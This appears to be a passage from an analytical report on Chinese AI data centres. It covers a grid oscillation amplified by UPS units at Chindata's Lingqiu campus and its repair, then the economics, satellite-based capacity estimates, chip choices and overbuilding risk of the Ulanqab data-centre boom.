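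incremental resistance = −V² ÷ P

For 80 MW at 110 kV, this is about −151 ohms. The load draws about 420 amperes in each of the line's three phases. If the voltage falls by 1%, the UPS units draw about 4 amperes more, while electric heaters of the same power would draw about 4 amperes less.

Heaters help to damp voltage swings on a grid because their current rises and falls with the voltage, which takes energy out of the swing. A constant-power load draws more current when the voltage is low, pulling it down further, and less when the voltage is high. This moves some energy from the steady supply into the swing.

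Whether the swing grows depends on the grid as well as the UPS. If its initial size is A₀, its size after t seconds is roughly

A = A₀ × e^(−dt)

where d is the sum of the damping from the grid and from the load. Suppose the grid contributes 0.3 per second and the UPS units −0.2. The total is 0.1, and the swing shrinks by nearly two thirds in ten seconds. If a change in the grid reduces its contribution to 0.1, the total becomes −0.1, and the swing grows to 2.7 times its size in the same period. The same UPS units could therefore run for years without trouble and then cause it when the grid around them changed.

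This only illustrates the principle, because a real UPS does not hold its power constant at every frequency. Its controls follow slow changes closely but cannot keep up with very fast ones. In between, control delays can put the current out of step with the voltage. The fault at Lingqiu lay in one such band, so the formula cannot give its actual size. A similar case in North America in 2022 had a frequency of 14.7 Hz, according to 中金在线's *AIDC实战再传捷报* (2026), an announcement about products from UPS maker Kstar (科士达). That is well below 50 Hz, so a monitor that detects only harmonics would miss it.

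### The repair

The negative damping came from how the controls behaved, so Chindata and its supplier could correct it with new software and settings. They checked the fix with an impedance scan, in which engineers apply small disturbances at many frequencies and measure how the current responds. The revised UPS passed on 21 May.

Installing the software took much longer because units of the same model had different parts and software depending on when Chindata had installed them. Engineers had to test each version and then upgrade the machines in batches. On 1 July, 66 days after the disturbance, they began testing a return to normal grid supply. They watched the system until 30 July and found nothing unusual. The grid company then confirmed that the 110 kV line met its requirements for formal connection.

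Chindata now checks daily for distortions between the harmonics, and it tests the UPS units for new halls across the full frequency range before using them. In November 2026 the company announced that it had installed a system at Lingqiu to detect and control oscillations. According to 中金在线's *秦淮数据推出GW级AIDC柔性互联电气架构* (2026), it had also nearly finished a simulation of a whole campus's power supply, detailed enough to reproduce disturbances lasting microseconds. It is applying the lessons to the design of its new site in Ulanqab.

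### Cause or amplifier

The detailed account comes from Chindata's side, and the company has an interest in presenting the event as a new technical problem that it helped to solve. Trade reports support the basic facts. Kstar's announcement and ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Becomes First to Shield China Power Grid* (2026) both describe a 2026 oscillation as the first in China to come from a large data centre. Neither mentions Lingqiu, but Kstar's announcement also dates the oscillation to April. The two reports are not fully independent evidence, since both promote UPS products that have passed the new tests.

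Chindata's side calls the event China's first grid oscillation triggered by an AI data centre, but it also says the experts found that the UPS units took part in the oscillation and amplified it. Under that finding, something else could have started the oscillation.

The physical evidence shows that the campus played a part in the oscillation. The oscillation came under control soon after Chindata disconnected the line, and the scans found a fault that could have fed it. The quiet weeks in July are weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the grid may no longer have been in the state that allowed the oscillation in April. Grid-side measurements of where the first swings began and how quickly they grew would help settle the question.

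The answer will matter more as data centre companies take on legal duties towards the grid. On 31 August 2026 China's energy regulator published draft technical requirements that would make large data centres carry out impedance scans and assess their oscillation risk. Revised regulations on power accidents, which take effect on 1 January 2027, give all parties connected to the grid the same responsibility for safety as power companies and users. Under such rules, a company like Chindata could have to show that its equipment is safe on a weak grid before it connects a campus, as well as pay for the diesel if something goes wrong.

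## Ulanqab: cheap power and a late start

Ulanqab is a city on the Inner Mongolian plateau, about 300 km north-west of Beijing. Alibaba opened its first data centre project there in 2020, but Chindata's subsidiary in the city had not begun business by June 2026. Electricity is cheap there, AI companies are building quickly, and Chindata's new owner already has an industrial base in the city.

### What Chindata is planning

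Chindata's Ulanqab subsidiary, 乌兰察布秦澜数据科技有限公司, is one of four subsidiaries it added after February 2026. HEC's June filing lists the group's eight main companies before then. Most have names that refer to Hebei, Datong, Zhangjiakou, Shanghai or Nantong, and none refers to Ulanqab. One of the eight could own a smaller company in the city, but Chindata is unlikely to have had a large campus there earlier.

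HEC is also raising money for the first three buildings of the 辉腾火山五号基地, or "Huiteng Volcano No. 5 base". The base is probably in Ulanqab, because its name resembles those of the Huitengxile grassland, which has large wind farms, and the city's numbered Ulan Hada volcanoes, which include a No. 5. The number therefore need not mean that Chindata has four other bases nearby. Chindata was also designing a new Ulanqab site in November 2026.

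HEC plans to put 2.45 billion yuan from its share sale into the three buildings, slightly more than for Lingqiu. At building costs similar to Huailai's, this would also pay for about 80 to 110 MW. The full base could be much larger, since these buildings are only part of its first phase.

HEC's papers for its July shareholders' meeting give neither the location nor the capacity of the base, so its status under the national plan is unclear. Only the Jining park belongs to the Horinger cluster, and the grassland and the volcanoes are both some distance from it. This suggests that the base is outside the cluster, although companies often name projects after landmarks elsewhere. The location could affect the help Chindata receives, because the regional government wants new data centres above a certain size to be in the cluster, and 80 MW, or about 32,000 standard racks, is more than ten times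 that size.

HEC's shareholders approved the fundraising on 10 July, according to the company's notice of the voting results, *2026年第一次临时股东会决议公告* (2026). HEC can spend its own or borrowed money first and repay itself from the share sale, so the pause in the stock exchange's review need not delay construction. But its ability to borrow is limited, because its liabilities would equal about 72% of its assets after the takeover.

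The shareholders also agreed that once HEC owns all of Chindata, HEC would guarantee Chindata's performance under its customer contracts. The guarantee has no fixed limit. If Chindata failed to meet its obligations to a customer in Ulanqab, HEC could have to pay.

### What cheaper electricity is worth

Large data centres in Ulanqab pay 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). To see what this means for a campus, suppose it has 100 MW of IT capacity, runs at full load and has Chindata's reported PUE of 1.21:

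annual use = 100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.21 ≈ 1.06 billion kWh

Each 0.1 yuan off the electricity price saves about 106 million yuan a year. In Ulanqab the annual electricity bill would be 318 to 371 million yuan. Prices in Beijing depend on voltage, contract and time of day, so the table shows the saving against three possible Beijing prices.

| Price elsewhere, yuan per kWh | Annual bill there, million yuan | Saving in Ulanqab, million yuan |
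|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 636 | 265–318 |
| 0.75 | 795 | 424–477 |
| 0.90 | 954 | 583–636 |

Caixin Global puts the saving for a 1,000 MW data centre at 5 billion yuan a year. Such a site would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the saving is 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour. This implies a price of around 0.90 yuan in the place used for comparison, which makes the comparison favourable to Ulanqab.

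Chindata's main alternatives to Ulanqab are Huailai and Lingqiu, where it already has large campuses, rather than Beijing. If power in Ulanqab were 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper than at those sites, a 100 MW campus would save 106 million yuan a year. That saving would be useful, but it would take more than 20 years to cover the cost of the building. Chindata might not keep all of it, since a large customer can bargain for a lower rent where power is cheap.

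HEC has its own reason to prefer Ulanqab, where it might supply some of the cheap power itself. It says its access to clean energy there could lower Chindata's operating costs, and it wants to combine power supply, equipment and data centres in one business.

### Climate, distance and green power

Ulanqab has an average temperature of 4.3°C and dry air, so outside air can cool a data centre for much of the year. Its altitude of about 1,500 metres helps keep it cool, but the air is roughly 14% thinner than at sea level, so fans must move more of it to remove the same amount of heat. The city also has plenty of open land for large campuses.

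Caixin Global reports a network latency of 4 milliseconds to Beijing, 350 km away. This assumes either a very direct cable or a one-way signal, but few customers would notice a slightly longer delay.

Alibaba says green power makes up 90% of its data centre's consumption in Ulanqab, compared with an average of 73.6% across its data centres in China. That would meet the national plan's 80% target for new data centres in the hubs. Alibaba's experience suggests that Chindata could also reach a high share, depending on the contracts it signs. As in Huailai, a campus with a high annual share could still use coal power on calm nights.

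Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud says companies train AI models in the west, where energy is cheap, and run finished models (inference) in the east, closer to users. Clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips have moved west of the Hu Huanyong Line, an imaginary line that divides China's crowded east from its thinly populated west. But Ulanqab's government wants both training and inference, and its three-year action plan, issued in 2025, covers both. The city is close enough to Beijing for most inference.

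### The building boom

Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years, and Ulanqab has been one of the main places for new construction. Caixin Global reports that the city had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, with total investment of more than 500 billion yuan. Huawei, Apple and the AI company DeepSeek have computing facilities there. Alibaba ran out of capacity in the city after demand jumped in late 2023, and it now operates nearly half of the data centres there.

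The electricity figures are better evidence of growth than the investment total, which may include buildings that are only planned. Internet data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85.2% more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 MW, up from roughly 500 MW.

Ulanqab has reportedly overtaken Zhangjiakou as China's largest base for AI computing. Zhangjiakou, with roughly 2,000 MW of capacity, may still be larger if ordinary data centres are included.

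VNET, a third-party operator that competes with Chindata, has one of the biggest new sites. It announced an agreement with the city government and the investment company Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings in March 2024, and workers began clearing land that month. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the site's IT capacity at 221 MW. At full load and a PUE of 1.2, the site would draw about 265 MW from the grid, equal to more than 60% of the increase in the city's average data centre power use over the year.

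VNET describes the campus as a site for training-related work on large language models. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips, but marks this as speculative. If Epoch AI is right, Chindata's probable main customer already rents from VNET in Ulanqab. ByteDance could then ask the two companies to compete for its next building, although its presence there would also make it a likely tenant for Chindata.

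### How Epoch AI measures a site from above

VNET's figures are estimates, which Epoch AI makes mainly from satellite images. The method works roughly like this:

1. Researchers compare images from different dates to see when builders clear land, install chillers and finish roofs.
2. They allow three months after a building's structure is complete for fitting it out, and count it as operational from then.
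3. They estimate IT capacity from the cooling equipment. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the amount of heat a building can remove indicates how much power its computers can use.
4. They judge which chips the site probably uses from what is available and what companies disclose, and convert the power into computing capacity.

The results for VNET show how quickly the site grew:

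| Date | Buildings in operation | IT capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1 | 38 MW | 21,000 |
| November 2025 | 3 | 171 MW | 94,000 |
| December 2025 | 4 | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Projected, third quarter of 2027 | 9 | 700 MW | 388,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Each row comes to about 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent because the estimate is based on Huawei's Ascend 910C chip throughout. If VNET uses a different chip, the computing estimate could be badly wrong even if the power estimate is right.

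The opening dates are uncertain too. VNET's first five buildings each took about a year from land clearing to operation, but the next four are likely to take about two. Epoch AI therefore allows for the ninth building opening as late as early 2028. VNET plans three clusters of around 1,000 MW or more by 2036, as part of a 10,000 MW programme.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates that Huawei's own site near Hohhot, the regional capital, has 170 MW of IT capacity and 81,000 H100-equivalents, from a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It projects 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The planned addition would need about 3 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kW at present, so Epoch AI seems to assume less efficient chips in the new halls. The campus could grow to 50 buildings, according to an unconfirmed report.

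Satellite images can sometimes show whether cooling equipment is running. In the satellite viewer for Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a picture from August 2026 shows coloured smears on some of the cooling fans of one building. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan appears in a slightly different position in each. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site, snow in the openings of some chillers suggested to Epoch AI that they were off, because warm air from working chillers would have melted it. Both clues help distinguish a working building from an empty one, but neither shows how heavily customers are using the computers inside.

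### The cost of chips and the value of speed

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of VNET's site at $8.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Its estimate for Huawei's site is nearly the same per megawatt despite the different chips, so both figures probably come from a general rule of thumb. They are still useful for comparing the value of cheap power with the cost of equipment.

At the exchange rate Caixin Global uses, a 100 MW AI site would cost about 26 billion yuan. The building would account for 2 to 3 billion, leaving roughly 23 billion for chips and other equipment. That equipment loses about 380 million yuan in value each month if the owner replaces it after five years. If power elsewhere costs 0.75 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a delay of about five weeks would cancel out a year's saving on electricity.

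This helps explain why companies care so much about construction time. Caixin Global reports that a modular data centre in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days, compared with 6 to 12 months for ordinary construction in China. Factory-made modules also cut costs by more than 10%. But the 100 days may leave out land clearing and grid connections. VNET's first building took about 15 months from the start of land clearing. At that pace, a site where clearing began in mid-2026 would open its first building in autumn 2027.

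Chindata has built quickly before, and a late start may matter less if it can do so again. A customer with idle chips might accept a higher electricity price elsewhere to start sooner. That would favour adding another phase at Lingqiu, where Chindata already has land and power connections, over opening a new campus.

### What chips Chindata's buildings hold

Little is known about the chips in Chindata's buildings. Its customers normally choose and install their own computers, and Chindata describes its business in terms of buildings and operations, without listing chip models. The cooling in Lingqiu's first building shows that the company prepared for dense AI equipment, but it does not reveal which equipment arrived.

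The three sites for which Epoch AI has published estimates show how much the choice matters:

| Site | Likely chips | Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 1.8 kW | 56,000 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 2.1 kW | 48,000 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 5.3 kW | 19,000 |

The same 100 MW could therefore power almost three times as much computing capacity with Ascend 910Cs as with H20s. This comparison somewhat understates the H20, which has fast memory and runs finished models better than its calculating speed suggests. A building full of ordinary servers would have far less AI capacity than any of these sites. Converting Chindata's megawatts into a number of AI chips would be misleading without knowing what its customers have installed.

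HEC may eventually own some of the computers as well as the buildings. It has a separate business selling computing services, for which it allows up to 60 billion yuan of guarantees in 2026, more than 24 times what it wants to raise for the first three buildings of the No. 5 base. HEC also plans to work with Chindata on liquid cooling for dense racks, and the two companies have presented a new direct-current power system for AI data centres.

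### The risk of building too much

Ulanqab risks overbuilding because so many developers have chosen it. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, including chips, the city's 500 billion yuan of investment would pay for about 1,950 MW of IT capacity. Assuming a PUE of 1.2, computers there used an average of roughly 770 MW in the first half of 2026, or about 40% of that capacity. Planned capacity therefore far exceeds current use, although the 40% is not a true utilisation rate because developers have yet to build some of the projects. The gap would be much wider if the investment total left out chips.

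The national target for existing buildings is to have at least 60% of racks in use. But a rack can count as in use even if the customer renting it runs few computers in it, so demand can be weak even when the rate is high.

Investors have reason to worry about oversupply at Chindata, and the company's debts would make an empty campus especially costly. When HEC first bought into Chindata in 2025, the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked HEC to explain the competition in the industry and warn shareholders of the risks, according to HEC's reply to the exchange. In its June filing, HEC warns that new entrants could take market share and start a price war.

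HEC's main answer is AI demand. In March 2026, people in China used more than 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) a day, over 1,000 times as many as in early 2024. Electricity use has grown far more slowly because models have become more efficient. The 85% rise in Ulanqab, which is still very fast, is a better guide to the demand for data centre buildings.

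HEC also quotes a Frost & Sullivan forecast that the Chinese data centre market will grow from 326 billion yuan in 2025 to 1,202 billion in 2030, or about 30% a year. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast that China's AI computing capacity will grow 2.7 times between 2025 and 2028. Even if both forecasts are right, one region could still have too many data centres. The critics are also partly worried about the growth in capacity itself.

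Chindata reported in the autumn of 2026 that customers were using over 90% of its capacity in service, well above the national target. Much of that success comes from building for one large customer. The figure is good evidence that Chindata's existing sites are busy, but weaker evidence of demand at Ulanqab, where the company has not announced a tenant. Chindata also plans more than 8,000 MW of capacity, about five times what it has running or under construction, so it would need far more demand than it serves today.

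Large projects also need national approval, which lets the central government limit speculative building. Officials can reject a project where too many racks are already empty, but they cannot know who will need AI capacity in five years. A signed long-term contract with a minimum payment would be a stronger sign of demand than approval. HEC could also fill some halls with its own computing business. That would raise Chindata's utilisation, but HEC would then have to find users for the computers as well as pay for the building.
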